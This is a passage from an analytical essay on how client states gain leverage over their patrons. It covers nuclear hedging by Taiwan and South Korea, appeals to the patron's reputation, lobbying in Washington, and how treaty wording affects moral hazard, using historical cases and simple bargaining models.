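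Taiwan relied more on concealment than on threats. It started a weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. The United States could offer little reassurance because it was seeking better relations with Beijing, and it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan at the end of the 1970s. It used pressure instead, blocking the purchase of a West German reprocessing plant, demanding that Taiwan hand over its plutonium, and shutting down a secret enrichment project in 1978. President Chiang Ching-kuo said that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate".

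Taiwan tried again to develop nuclear weapons in the 1980s, until the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, an American informant, defected with details of the programme. Washington threatened to stop supplying heavy water, and Taiwan closed the reactor that used it. The defence treaty between them had lapsed years before, so a threat to end it cannot explain Washington's success. Lanoszka credits American intelligence more than sanctions, because Washington had to discover the programme before it could punish Taiwan for it.

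Miller thinks American pressure became more credible in the 1970s, and that West Germany may not have expected harsh treatment in the 1960s. Lanoszka objects that Washington dealt with South Korea and Taiwan quietly, so other governments may not have noticed. He adds that both clients later resumed suspicious nuclear work. These relapses suggest that pressure does not end a client's interest for good. They are weaker evidence on whether fear of sanctions discouraged other governments from starting, because a programme that never began leaves little trace.

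### Why the patron can often forbid the bomb

The clients that most wanted nuclear weapons were often the ones their patron could most easily stop. They wanted the weapons because they depended on a patron that might abandon them, but that dependence also let the patron pressure them by threatening to withhold support. France depended less on American help and built a fully independent arsenal.

A patron's threat to leave is strongest against a new nuclear programme, which is also when the client's threat to build is weakest. If the patron left at once, a client that needed six years to build a bomb would spend those years without either a patron or a bomb, while a client that needed only six months might take the risk.

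If a patron threatens to withdraw its protection and has to follow through, the client loses its main reason not to build the bomb, and the patron loses most of its influence. Cutting off loans or reactor fuel avoids this problem because it punishes the client without removing its protection. Such pressure worked better against South Korea and Taiwan than it would have against West Germany, which was richer and had its own nuclear industry. In the 1960s American officials linked keeping their troops in West Germany to its purchases of American weapons, but the payments still fell behind.

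### South Korea since 2023

On 11 January 2023 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, said that if the threat from North Korea grew worse, his country might build its own nuclear weapons, and could do so quickly. He added that it would rely on American protection for now. That April he and President Biden issued the Washington Declaration, in which the United States promised to make every effort to consult South Korea before using nuclear weapons in Korea, to send a ballistic missile submarine to visit South Korea, and to set up a Nuclear Consultative Group for the two governments to discuss nuclear planning. Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

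Yoon's remark may have won a more prominent agreement and a permanent group, but it probably did not create the American wish to reassure him. The outcome and the order of events seem to fit the bargain that Volpe describes, in which a client renounces nuclear weapons again in return for reassurance, and polls showing that about 70 percent of South Koreans wanted a national arsenal made the remark harder to dismiss. But Washington also had its own reasons to do more. North Korea tested a record number of missiles in 2022, and in November of that year the two governments had already agreed to strengthen consultation and joint planning against it.

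The United States also gave up little. The American president kept sole authority over the weapons, and some people in Seoul called the deal a consolation prize. Volpe attributes the modest result to South Korea's position just short of the peak. It has an advanced nuclear industry, but its agreements with the United States have kept it from enriching uranium or reprocessing fuel on a large scale. It also has a great deal to lose by building a bomb. APLN's *Drivers and Constraints of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that South Korean opponents of the bomb argue that the United States, Japan, the European Union and China would all put legal and economic pressure on the country, badly damaging its high-technology industries.

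In 2025 South Korea got more from a different American president, Donald Trump, without threatening to build nuclear weapons. Yoon had lost office after declaring martial law, and his successor, Lee Jae-myung, did not want nuclear weapons. In October Lee publicly asked Trump for fuel for nuclear-powered submarines, which he said would carry only conventional arms and would ease the burden on American forces. In a joint statement on 14 November, the United States approved the submarines and supported a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes. The statement also covered $350 billion of South Korean investment in the United States and a South Korean promise to raise defence spending to 3.5 percent of national income.

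The investment and the military spending explain these concessions better than fear of a South Korean bomb does. Washington had refused to allow enrichment for decades because of that fear, so it would be odd to permit it for a client suspected of wanting a weapon. American officials may still have considered the possibility that South Korea would build one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) chose South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey for close study as potential proliferators.

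The statement left much to negotiate, including where the submarine fuel would come from. But if South Korea builds a large enrichment plant, it will move towards the point where Volpe thinks a client's leverage is greatest. He warned in 2024 that helping Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium would oblige Washington to offer more concessions later to keep the Saudis from going further. The same reasoning applies to South Korea, where a later president could repeat Yoon's threat with an enrichment plant to back it up.

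## The patron's reputation as a source of leverage

A client with no nuclear programme, no second patron and nothing its patron badly needs may still be risky to refuse, because the patron's other allies may take a refusal as a sign of how it would treat them. A patron that expects this may give the client what it wants just to keep the others from concluding this.

In such a case most of C, the damage the patron fears, comes from the other allies. Suppose the patron would lose 15 by conceding, and the client is certain to complain in public if the patron refuses. Refusing would lose the patron only 5 in the client's goodwill. But the patron has ten other allies, each worth 40, and its leaders think the complaint would give each a 5 percent chance of leaving. That adds an expected loss of 20, for a total of 25, so the patron concedes. If its leaders put the chance at 1 percent, the total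 expected loss from refusing is only 9, and they refuse.

### Loyalty coercion

Spindel calls this tactic "loyalty coercion". The client says that its patron is abandoning or mistreating it, and asks for weapons as proof that the charge is false. The client is threatening the patron's reputation, so it does not need bases or votes to withhold.

A client can try to use its patron's reputation as leverage only if the patron's leaders believe that how they treat one ally affects their commitments to the rest, and if there is an audience that would care about the client's complaint. Israel lacked such an audience in the 1960s. Its leaders spoke of a "special relationship" with Washington, echoing the British one, but Western European governments saw Israel as a customer for their own arms and did not take its treatment as a sign of how Washington would treat them. A complaint from West Germany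 worried American officials far more, because other Europeans might conclude that they could not rely on the United States either. A client whose complaints would not move other allies can instead hint to its patron that it might change sides, as Jordan did with its talk of Soviet weapons.

How much leverage a client gains from its patron's reputation depends on the client's own record. An ally can plausibly say that it deserves better treatment if it has consulted its patron, backed it in public and perhaps sent troops to its wars, but not if it has worked against its patron.

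A patron accused of neglect can respond in two ways, and often does both. It can dispute the client's story, as American officials did when they explained that they were cutting military aid worldwide and had not singled anyone out. It can also send arms, hold joint exercises or arrange visits to make the accusation look false. Arms work especially well because they are more visible than money.

### Taiwan succeeds and Pakistan fails

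Spindel's example of success is Taiwan in the 1970s, when Washington was moving towards recognising Beijing and had good reason to stop arming the island. In January 1975 the State Department wrote that the supply of arms "cannot be an open-ended process". Taiwan's leaders kept reminding the Americans of their loyalty, including their offer of bases for the Vietnam War. In 1974 Premier Chiang Ching-kuo wrote to President Ford that their friendship set an example for America's other friends in Asia and the Pacific.

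Washington kept supplying Taiwan with arms. In December 1972, after a year and a half of requests, it let Taiwan build F-5E fighters, and in 1976 it approved missiles, jets and helicopters explicitly to maintain Taiwan's confidence. Sales rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, even though the United States had by then recognised Beijing and ended its defence treaty with Taipei. Henry Kissinger explained that the United States did not need Taiwan, but that a sudden reversal would affect "other friendly countries".

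This is good evidence that American leaders believed in linked commitments, but weaker evidence that they got the idea from Taiwan's complaints. Spindel quotes a "Vice Premier Teng" who told Kissinger in October 1975 that European visitors doubted America's willingness to defend them, and treats him as Taiwanese. He was almost certainly Deng Xiaoping, whom Kissinger met in Beijing that month. Washington also had other reasons to supply the arms. Taiwan had lent it older fighters for South Vietnam shortly before it approved the F-5E, and Congress strongly supported arms for Taiwan in the law that governed relations after 1979. And Taiwan still lost the treaty and American recognition, which it most wanted to keep.

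Pakistan's unsuccessful attempt began in much the same way. In October 1955 General Ayub Khan, who later became president, told an American official that he could not trust American promises, that the Saudi king felt the same, and that governments in Iran, Iraq and Lebanon were watching. Washington worried about the effect in the Middle East, but the jets and tanks Pakistan received in 1958 had already been part of the original agreement.

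Ayub then undercut his own case by threatening to turn to China. Between 1959 and 1961 Pakistan asked seven times for F-104 fighters before it got any. In 1963 it signed trade, border and aviation agreements with Beijing, and it criticised the American war in Vietnam. After Pakistan fought India over Kashmir in 1965, the United States embargoed arms to its ally, and the next year the State Department concluded that no likely amount of military aid would "add significant leverage".

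Spindel attributes the contrast to loyalty, but the two clients differed in other ways. Pakistan, unlike Taiwan, had used American weapons in a war against a country that Washington was courting. Taiwan's record was not spotless either, if Chiang Kai-shek really tried to draw the United States into war over the offshore islands in 1958. Pakistan's later history also suggests that a patron will overlook disloyalty when it needs a client badly enough. In the 1980s Pakistan was as close to China as ever, but Washington needed its help in Afghanistan and sold it F-16s. Relations warmed again in Donald Trump's second term, but an expert interviewed by War on the Rocks in 2025 still advised caution about supporting Pakistan's F-16s, doubting that they gave Washington any influence over Pakistan's military behaviour.

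### Do others really draw the conclusion?

Schelling gave the classic defence of accepting losses to protect a reputation in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he argued that the United States had to react in one place because otherwise the Soviet Union would not believe it would react in another. He thought Americans had died in Korea largely to save face for their country and the United Nations, and that it had been worth it. President Johnson applied the same reasoning to allies when he said that defeat in Vietnam would destroy every nation's confidence in American protection.

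Jonathan Mercer challenged this in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), a study of crises before the First World War. He drew on psychological research suggesting that when an ally does what we want, we tend to attribute this to circumstances, and when it lets us down, we blame its character. So a patron that fights for one ally earns no credit with the others, who assume that its interests required it. A patron that backs down may get a bad reputation, but observers do not always expect it to back down next time. Simón (2021), in *H-Diplo Article Review 1063*, quotes Mercer's advice that fighting to impress adversaries is "unnecessary" and fighting to impress allies is "unwise".

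In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press argued that leaders judge a threat's credibility by the power and interests behind it at the time. One of his cases was Berlin, where Khrushchev let one deadline after another pass between 1958 and 1961. If past behaviour mattered most, Western leaders should have stopped taking him seriously. Press found that they took him more seriously as Soviet military power grew. But Press studied how adversaries judge each other, and an ally deciding whether to stay under a patron's protection may reason differently.

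Later statistical work partly supports the idea that reputation matters. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2015) pointed out that studies of crises measure its effects too late, because by the time a crisis starts, each side has already accounted for the other's past conduct in estimating its interests. They instead examined which countries faced new challenges, and found that those that had backed down in earlier disputes faced more. Douglas Gibler (2008) found that leaders with a record of breaking alliance commitments had more trouble forming new alliances. A patron facing a client's complaints has a somewhat different fear, that its existing allies will leave.

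A recount of wartime alliances by Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann (2018) suggests that existing allies tolerate a great deal from their patrons. States honoured their commitments in about 50 percent of cases between 1816 and 2003, but in only 22 percent after 1945. On this kind of count, the United States kept none of its commitments after the Second World War, yet most of its alliances have lasted. Such counts make patrons look less reliable than they are, because they include only wars that broke out and omit promises that deterred an attack. Still, if allies left whenever their patron failed someone else, more of them would probably have gone.

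Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2021) asked Americans whether their country should defend a foreign state against invasion, and varied at random whether that state was an ally. An alliance raised support for intervening by roughly 30 percentage points, partly because respondents thought that staying out would damage America's reputation. So voters may share their leaders' belief that commitments are linked, which would make it harder for a president to ignore a client's complaint. The experiment did not test how foreign governments would react.

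### Allies who wanted less loyalty

Mercer and Schelling both assume that allies like to see their patron stand by its other allies. The Australian scholar Iain Henry disputes this in *What Allies Want* (2020). He argues that an ally wants its patron to be reliable, meaning that the two agree on which interests matter and how to pursue them. A patron can be unreliable by being too timid, which raises the fear of abandonment, or too aggressive, which raises the fear of entrapment. An ally may therefore be glad when its patron fails to support another ally.

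Henry tested this on the offshore islands crisis of 1954–1955, using American and Australian archives. Secretary of State Dulles warned that a retreat would have disastrous effects in South Korea, Japan and the Philippines. Of the seven allies whose reactions Henry traced, only South Korea and the Philippines wanted more firmness. Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan feared war and would have liked the Nationalists to leave the islands. When Dulles proposed a public guarantee of Quemoy, the British reminded him that he had said holding it might take nuclear weapons, and asked whether it was worth that. Britain and New Zealand also worked with Washington on a ceasefire resolution at the United Nations, partly to restrain the Americans.

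Dulles was thus right about two of the three countries he named but wrong about Japan, the most important. South Korea's alarm also deserves some suspicion, since an ally may say it is losing faith in its patron to further its own aims. South Korea's foreign minister told Dulles that Quemoy could become a "symbol", but its ambassador in Taipei publicly hoped that a wider war would let South Korea attack the North.

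Henry's finding changes the earlier example. If only three of the ten allies would be upset by a refusal, the expected loss from refusing falls from 25 to 11, which is less than the 15 the patron loses by conceding. If the other seven fear a war and the concession gives each a 5 percent chance of drifting away, the expected loss from conceding rises by another 14. Conceding to look loyal would then damage the patron's alliances more than refusing would.

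The evidence comes from only one crisis, and Henry concedes that South Korea and the Philippines behaved much as Mercer would predict. Simón adds that the theory explains little about peacetime, and that the new American treaty with Taiwan was deliberately vague about the islands, so it is not clear what loyalty required of the United States. Simón also suggests that an ally may not mind its patron's failures in a distant region if they leave more forces to protect it.

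Commitments do seem to be linked, but loosely and not always in the way leaders fear. In May 1950, after American troops had left South Korea and Washington had wavered in its support for the Chinese Nationalists, Japan secretly told the United States that it wanted American forces to stay after the occupation ended. In the 1970s, President Carter's plan to withdraw troops from South Korea led Japan to cooperate more closely with South Korea's military. In both cases, Japan grew nervous about how the United States treated its neighbours but did not align with America's rivals.

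A client gains leverage whenever the patron's leaders believe that refusing it would frighten their other allies, even if they are wrong. American leaders went on believing this for months in 1954–1955, even after their own diplomats had reported that several allies wanted them to refuse. Whether they were wise to concede, however, depends a great deal on whether the belief was true. A patron could do better by asking its other allies what they want before it answers a client's complaint. It should also consider that allies watching for signs of abandonment can see from a concession that complaining works. *Reliability and Alliance Interdependence* (Henry, 2022) adds that a patron can make an example of one ally to show the rest what conduct it will accept.

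### A president who discounts allied opinion

If the leverage depends on a belief, it should weaken under a leader who does not hold it. In 2020 Trump announced that about 12,000 American troops would leave Germany. German officials protested that their country was a steadfast ally, but Trump did not change the plan. Joe Biden froze the withdrawal soon after taking office. Spindel counts the freeze as a success for the German complaint, though Biden needed little persuading.

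Trump's second term is a harder test of whether a patron's reputation gives its client leverage. In December 2025 he approved a record $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan. But after meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, he said he was holding a further $14 billion package "in abeyance and it depends on China", according to Fortune's *Trump thinks Taiwan is a 'very good negotiating chip' with China* (2026). American presidents had often worried that other allies would see them trading Taiwan away, but Trump described the trade on television. Finley's *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (2026) reports that he had also asked Xi whether China would like to buy American arms. In early November the package was still stalled, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election* (2026).

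Taiwan's government did not publicly accuse him of betrayal. Its president's office said that it was grateful for his support, that American policy had not changed and American law provided for the sales. In September the defence minister also insisted that arms sales were unchanged, as ABC News' *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026) reports. One would expect this if Spindel is right about the first condition. Accusing a president of disloyalty achieves little if he does not mind the charge, and it might annoy him.

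But the delay may have other causes. eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026) notes that the sale could endanger a trade truce with China, that Xi had warned Trump of "conflict" over Taiwan, and that American officials were checking whether they had enough weapons left for operations against Iran. For these reasons, a president who cared more about allied opinion might also have hesitated.

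It is too early to say whether other allies will distance themselves, but so far many have responded by paying more. South Korea promised investment and higher defence spending in 2025, and NATO's members agreed that June to aim for 5 percent of national income on defence and related spending by 2035. Taiwan's parliament passed a $25 billion defence bill in May 2026. Russia, China and North Korea also gave these governments reasons to spend, so Trump's indifference was not the only cause. Still, a patron might benefit from looking unreliable if its allies react by spending more on defence, as Henry pointed out in 2020, though this works only while those allies have no better alternative.

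Taiwan may still get its weapons through smaller, quieter sales. An American official said in October that the chances of splitting the package "have gone way up", and some Taiwanese officials said they did not care how many packages the weapons came in.

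## Client influence inside the patron's politics

A client that cannot persuade the patron's president can look for help elsewhere in the government. When President Carter was ending the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress wrote continued arms sales into law. If the patron's government is divided, a client can approach armed services that want bases, legislators who vote on aid, ministries that draft the budgets, parties that want donors, and the press, whose coverage can embarrass the others.

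*Transgovernmental Relations and International Organizations* (Keohane and Nye, 1974) describes an "asymmetry of coherence", in which the small state has one policy while the large state has several. It names Spain, Nationalist China, Israel and Canada as countries that used this advantage to make up for their lack of power.

Friends inside the patron's politics add a term to the bargaining inequality. Call it R, the political price that the patron's leader pays for refusing. The leader concedes when

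D + F < p × C + R

Suppose that conceding would do the patron 15 units of harm and refusing would be expected to do only 10, so the leader should refuse. If refusing would also lose him votes in Congress worth 8 to him, he concedes, and his country is 5 worse off than if he had refused. *The Best Foreign Policy Money Can Buy?*, a dissertation on foreign lobbying, describes such deals as exchanging a private good for a policy concession. R, the leader's political loss from refusing, can also be negative, because he gains by refusing a client that voters dislike.

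Whether this political pressure counts as client leverage depends on who creates it. James treats diaspora campaigns as a form of lobbying. But when an embassy hires a lobbyist, the client is acting, whereas citizens who press their own representatives may be acting on their own convictions. If they are, the client benefits without exercising leverage by Baldwin's test. American law draws a similar distinction. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 covers people who act "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, whether or not they are paid, but not people who merely sympathize with a foreign government.

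### Three campaigns in Washington

"China Lobby" was critics' name for a loose group of Americans who wanted more support for Chiang Kai-shek. It included the publisher Henry Luce, the textile importer Alfred Kohlberg and Congressman Walter Judd, a former missionary in China. Most of them needed no instructions from Chiang, but his government also paid registered lobbyists. One of these, William Goodwin, said he entertained about a hundred members of Congress a year and had won over perhaps half of them. President Truman suspected Chiang's circle was paying for its lobbying out of American aid, but nobody proved it.

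The lobby helped to get Chiang the 1948 aid but could not get him the intervention he needed. It probably had more effect after his defeat, when it made recognising Beijing look politically dangerous. This is partly inference, because Chinese troops had killed Americans in Korea and most voters would have opposed recognition anyway. When Nixon, a Republican with a long anti-communist record, went to Beijing in 1972, he suffered less political damage than his predecessors had feared.

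South Korea's campaign in the 1970s was much more clearly the work of a foreign state. It began around the time Nixon decided to withdraw an American division. Tongsun Park, a Korean businessman, earned about $9 million in commissions on American rice sales to South Korea and spent part of it on members of Congress. In 1978 he testified under immunity that he had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to about thirty current and former members. Richard Hanna, a former congressman, went to prison, and the House reprimanded three sitting members. A House subcommittee also obtained plans by South Korea's intelligence service to influence Congress, the press and universities.

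Park denied that he was Seoul's agent, but investigators concluded that the intelligence service had helped him keep his rice business. It is much less clear what the money bought. Congress did fund a $1.5 billion programme to modernise South Korea's army, but Nixon had asked for it to make up for the withdrawal of American troops. The damage from exposure is easier to see. In 1978 the House voted to cut off $56 million in food aid because Seoul would not let its former ambassador testify.

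South Vietnam's contacts in 1968 were with the Republicans, who were out of power. On 31 October, five days before the presidential election, President Johnson announced a halt to the bombing of North Vietnam so that wider peace talks could begin. Two days later, President Thieu said South Vietnam would not attend. Nixon, the Republican candidate, won the election by less than one percentage point.

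The contacts themselves are well documented. Nixon had met South Vietnam's ambassador, Bui Diem, that July, together with Anna Chennault, a Republican fundraiser who became a go-between. On 2 November an FBI wiretap recorded Chennault passing the ambassador a message from her "boss", whom she did not name, to hold on because "we are gonna win". The biographer John Farrell later found notes from 22 October in which Nixon's aide H. R. Haldeman recorded an instruction to keep Chennault "working on" South Vietnam. Nixon denied to Johnson that he had interfered.

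We can only infer that these messages changed Thieu's mind. He objected to negotiating with the southern communists as a separate party, and he could see for himself that Nixon was likely to offer him better terms. Bui Diem denied that there had been any deal. Still, the election gave Thieu something like a second patron. He could compare Johnson's demands with what he expected from Johnson's successor, and he risked little by waiting a few days. He expected too much of Nixon, who eventually forced him to accept a peace agreement.

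### The dispute over pro-Israel lobbying

The best-known argument about a client's friends in American politics is *The Israel Lobby*, a 2006 essay by John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, who expanded it into a book the next year. They argued that American policy in the Middle East came "almost entirely from domestic politics". The idea was not new, as MERIP's *The Israel Lobby in Perspective* (2007) points out, but two prominent scholars of international relations had now adopted it.

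Mearsheimer and Walt (2009), in *Is It Love or the Lobby?*, try to explain why the United States attaches so few conditions to its help for Israel, not why it supports Israel's existence, which they also support. Israel was receiving more than $3 billion a year, or over $500 per citizen, although it ranked 29th in the world for income per head. The aid continued while Israel built settlements on occupied land, a policy every president since Johnson had opposed. Mearsheimer and Walt accept that Israel was a strategic asset during the Cold War, but think it has since become a liability. Polls showed that Americans liked Israel but wanted a more even-handed policy. They therefore attribute the scarcity of conditions to an interest group with ample money, committed members and weak opponents.

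John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt define the Israel lobby as a loose coalition of Americans who work to shape policy in Israel's favour. In *The Blind Man and the Elephant in the Room*, their reply to the political scientist Robert Lieberman, they stress that it does not include Israeli officials, control policy or win every dispute. They consider its methods as legitimate as those of the farm lobby. Figures on registered foreign lobbying are consistent with their view that the lobby is American. In Pevehouse and Vabulas's *Who Lobbies*, Israel ranks tenth for filings over fifty years, behind Japan, Canada, Taiwan and others. If Israel has exceptional influence in Washington, hired foreign agents are not the main reason.

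Critics offer other explanations for the same policies. Jerome Slater, who is even more critical of American policy than Mearsheimer and Walt are, attributes that policy to cultural and religious affinity and broad public support. Others point to shared enemies, intelligence and military technology. Presidents may also believe in the relationship themselves. Joe Biden, who called himself a Zionist, plainly did. Lieberman objects that Mearsheimer and Walt chose too many cases in which strong lobbying accompanied pro-Israel policy. The Washington Institute's *Israel Lobby Realistic Assessment* asks whether the officials who made the policies agree that the lobby caused them. That is a fair question, although Mearsheimer and Walt count the institute as part of the lobby.

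Presidents have often overcome clients' influence in American politics when they were determined to. Eisenhower made Israel leave the Sinai in 1957. Reagan sold radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia in 1981, although the Senate came within a few votes of stopping him. In 2015 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, addressed Congress against Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran, with strong support from American groups, but the agreement survived.

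Mearsheimer and Walt reply that counting wins and losses is the wrong test, because a president may water down a policy or never propose it for fear of a fight. They cite Aaron David Miller, a longtime American negotiator, who admitted that he and his colleagues practised "preemptive self-censorship" about ideas Israel disliked. This is good evidence that expected opposition affected what officials proposed, but it does not show how much policy would have changed without it.

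Several kinds of evidence could help distinguish between the explanations. If the lobby is decisive, internal records should show officials dropping policies they favoured on strategic grounds because they expected political opposition at home. If presidents' convictions are decisive, policy should change with the president even when the lobby's strength does not. Comparing Israel with other clients would also help. Egypt has no comparable lobby, but has received about $1.3 billion in military aid in most years since the 1980s and has kept most of it despite its human rights record. That suggests strategy can also produce lenient treatment, though Egypt's aid began with its peace treaty with Israel, so the two cases are not independent.

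Mearsheimer and Walt make one of these tests harder to apply by counting some officials as members of the lobby if they were attached to Israel before entering public service. An adviser who favours Israel from conviction then counts as evidence of the lobby's influence, though he could equally be evidence for the critics. Their argument is most convincing about Congress, where both they and Slater see the lobby as strong, and less convincing about presidents, whom they too describe as less sensitive to pressure.

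### What registered lobbying buys

The law on foreign agents has produced a large public record. Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2024) counted nearly 130,000 political activities that registered agents reported in 2022 and 2023, along with more than $14 million in campaign contributions. But embassy staff doing their ordinary work do not have to register, so the record leaves out most diplomacy. Pevehouse and Vabulas find that American allies hire fewer lobbyists in the long run, perhaps because they have better access through official channels. They also find that countries lobby more when their main rival does, so rivals may partly offset each other's spending.

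The largest study, *Foreign Influence in US Politics* (Grotteria, Miller and Naaraayanan, 2024), links aid to meetings between foreign agents and American officials. It covers more than 230,000 meetings from 2000 to 2018 and compares each country with itself over time. It estimates that when a country doubles its meetings with members of Congress, it receives roughly 7 percent more aid, although this result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Doubling meetings with an executive agency is associated with roughly 18 percent more aid from that agency. The larger figure for agencies makes sense because Congress mostly sets the totals, while agencies decide much of how the aid is divided among countries.

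The cause could run the other way, since a country with more aid at stake has more reason to ask for meetings. Grotteria and colleagues acknowledge this, and they avoid the problem when they study local subsidies to companies. When a legislator died, companies from countries whose agents had met him became 5 percentage points less likely to receive subsidies in his area, and the amounts fell by about 70 percent. The subsidies did not cause the deaths, so this is much better evidence that connections matter. But it is not evidence about aid, and one legislator is linked far more directly to a factory than to a country's aid.

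In *Can Poor Countries Lobby for More US Bilateral Aid?*, Montes-Rojas (2013) studied poorer countries' spending on lobbyists from 1997 to 2009. He estimated that a 1 percent increase in spending raised aid by about 0.07 percent in the long run, so doubling spending would raise aid by about 5 percent. The short-run effect fell by half or more after he controlled for trade with the United States, voting at the United Nations and natural disasters. Past aid did not predict later lobbying, which counts against the simple explanation that more aid led to more lobbying. But a government that expects a fight over next year's aid may hire lobbyists beforehand, and this test would not detect that.

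Lobbying may also change what the patron believes about a client. *Nudging the Needle* (Pevehouse and Vabulas, 2019) compared the State Department's human rights reports with Amnesty International's from 1976 to 2012 and found that governments that lobbied more got more favorable American reports. Congress can use these reports when it decides on aid, so a client with a better report may not have to bargain at all.

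The evidence on legislators' actions is thinner. Grotteria and colleagues found that a legislator's chance of sponsoring a favourable tariff bill rose from 0.04 to 0.09 percent with one more meeting with agents in a month. That is still a very small chance, and the agents may have sought out legislators who were already planning a bill.

US rules on arms sales favor clients that have the president's support. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti 2025) describes how congressional control has eroded since the 1980s, so that the executive can generally sell what it likes unless Congress acts to stop it. The president can veto a law blocking a sale, and 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. In September 2016 the Senate refused to block a $1.15 billion arms sale to Saudi Arabia. A week later Congress overrode Obama's veto of a bill that let families of the victims of the September 11 attacks sue the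 Saudi government. POGO's *Saudi Arabia Lobbying Efforts in Spotlight* recounts how Saudi Arabia lobbied hard on both. The bill was harder to stop because senators did not want to explain opposing it, while few voters were watching the arms sale.

### When opinion turns

Israel's recent experience shows how a client can lose some of its influence in its patron's politics. In February 2025 Gallup found that 46 percent of Americans sympathised more with the Israelis and 33 percent more with the Palestinians. A year later the figures were 36 and 41 percent. Fifteen senators voted to block arms for Israel in April 2025, 27 in July 2025 and 40 in April 2026, all from the Democratic caucus, though the war with Iran may have influenced the last vote. For some Democrats, pro-Israel backing seems to have become a political liability. Seth Moulton, a congressman running for the Senate, announced in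 October 2025 that he would return donations from AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobbying organisation.

These changes also partly test Slater's explanation. If broad public support were the main cause of American policy, aid should have begun to fall. Instead, the United States kept supplying arms, which fits better with the influence of organised groups or a president's own views. But most Republicans still sympathised with Israel, and they controlled both Congress and the White House, so the policy may have followed the opinion of the party in power. The ten-year agreement under which Israel receives $38 billion expires in 2028, and the terms of any successor will be better evidence. Netanyahu said in January 2026 that he wanted to taper off American military aid within a decade.

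Foreign agents have continued to donate to American campaigns, giving well over $7 million between January 2025 and February 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foreign agents pump cash into campaigns ahead of 2026 elections* (2026). Those working for Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were among the largest donors. But the Saudi defeat in 2016 suggests that lobbyists are least useful to a client once voters are paying attention.

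### Patrons without open politics

Soviet clients had no voters, independent newspapers or opposition candidates to appeal to in Moscow. Walter Ulbricht could appeal to other Soviet leaders, but he could not put electoral pressure on Khrushchev over Berlin.

The Soviet government was divided over Afghanistan, where the KGB and the Soviet army favoured different factions of the ruling party. As the army prepared to leave in January 1989, the Afghan president, Najibullah, wanted it to strike the forces of Ahmad Shah Massoud, with whom Soviet officers had been seeking a truce. The Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took Najibullah's side, and the strikes went ahead. Shevardnadze also supported Najibullah's request for a Soviet brigade to relieve the city of Kandahar, but Gorbachev's advisers objected and Gorbachev refused.

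A client can therefore exploit divisions in a closed government too, but it has fewer people to approach and depends more on whether the leader listens to them. It also cannot wait for a known election date, as Thieu did. Soviet clients' larger gains, such as the Berlin Wall and North Korea's aid, owed more to Moscow's fear that a client would collapse or turn to a rival patron than to any political damage a Soviet leader would have suffered at home.

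## Whether protection makes allies reckless

A promise of protection can make a client bolder even if the client asks its patron for nothing more, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a client would gain 100 by winning a war and lose 80 by losing it. Alone, it has a 30 percent chance of winning, so its expected result is 30 − 56, or −26, and it stays at peace. With its patron's help, its chance rises to 60 percent and its expected result to 60 − 32, or +28, so it starts the war.

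The client may be unsure whether help will come. If q is the probability of help, the client's expected result is 28q − 26(1 − q), which is positive when q is above about 48 percent. The patron can keep the client at peace by leaving enough doubt to keep q below that level.

But the enemy's decision also depends on q. Suppose the enemy will attack unless the client has at least a 40 percent chance of winning. The client's overall chance is 30 percent plus 30 percent of q, so q has to be at least 33 percent. Any q between 33 and 48 percent then deters the enemy and restrains the client. But if the enemy will attack unless the client's chance is at least 50 percent, q has to be at least 67 percent, and the patron can't do both with one vague promise.

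The patron can instead promise to help only if the enemy attacks first. A client that starts a war is then back at −26, while one that is attacked gets full support. This works only if the patron can tell who started the war and would stand aside if its client started it. A patron that would lose a great deal from its client's defeat may help anyway, and the client may know it.

### How treaties are worded

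Governments use all of these solutions. The political scientist Brett Benson, in *Constructing International Security* (2012), sorted 259 alliances formed between 1816 and 2000 to deter attacks on their members. In 139 of them the members promised help only if an outsider started the conflict, and in 74 they promised it unconditionally. The other 46 left members free to stay out.

The American treaty with Taiwan in 1954 belongs to the last group, and Dulles called the approach "deterrence by uncertainty". Benson thinks Washington could commit itself more firmly to Taiwan than to the offshore islands because the islands gave Chiang Kai-shek more chances to provoke a war. Skirmishes around the islands were constant, so the Americans would have struggled to tell who had fired first.

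Schelling thought such loopholes weakened the threat to Beijing. Benson replies that Schelling overlooked the client, whose behaviour also depends on how firm the promise is. The vague promise gave Chiang less reason to expect support for a war, but it may also have encouraged Beijing to shell Quemoy in 1958.

In Benson's theory, a patron most needs to make its promise conditional or vague when it disagrees with its client about how to settle the client's disputes. A powerful patron must be especially careful, because its help does more to improve the client's chances. It might try to promise only limited help, but the client may doubt that a great power would accept defeat once it had joined a war.

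Benson tested the effect of treaty terms in *Unpacking Alliances* (2011), also using data from 1816 to 2000. Alliances that promised unconditional support for changing the status quo were associated with a 249 percent increase in the likelihood that a member would start a conflict, but they made up only about a tenth of military alliances. Deterrent alliances that promised support only if an enemy attacked first were associated with an 18 percent fall in the likelihood that an outsider would start a conflict with a member. Deterrent alliances that allowed members to strike first in self-defence could make violent attacks on their members more likely.

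The 249 percent figure is weak evidence of moral hazard, because governments that already want a war have reason to sign such treaties. For example, Hitler's ambitions predated the Pact of Steel that Germany and Italy signed in 1939.

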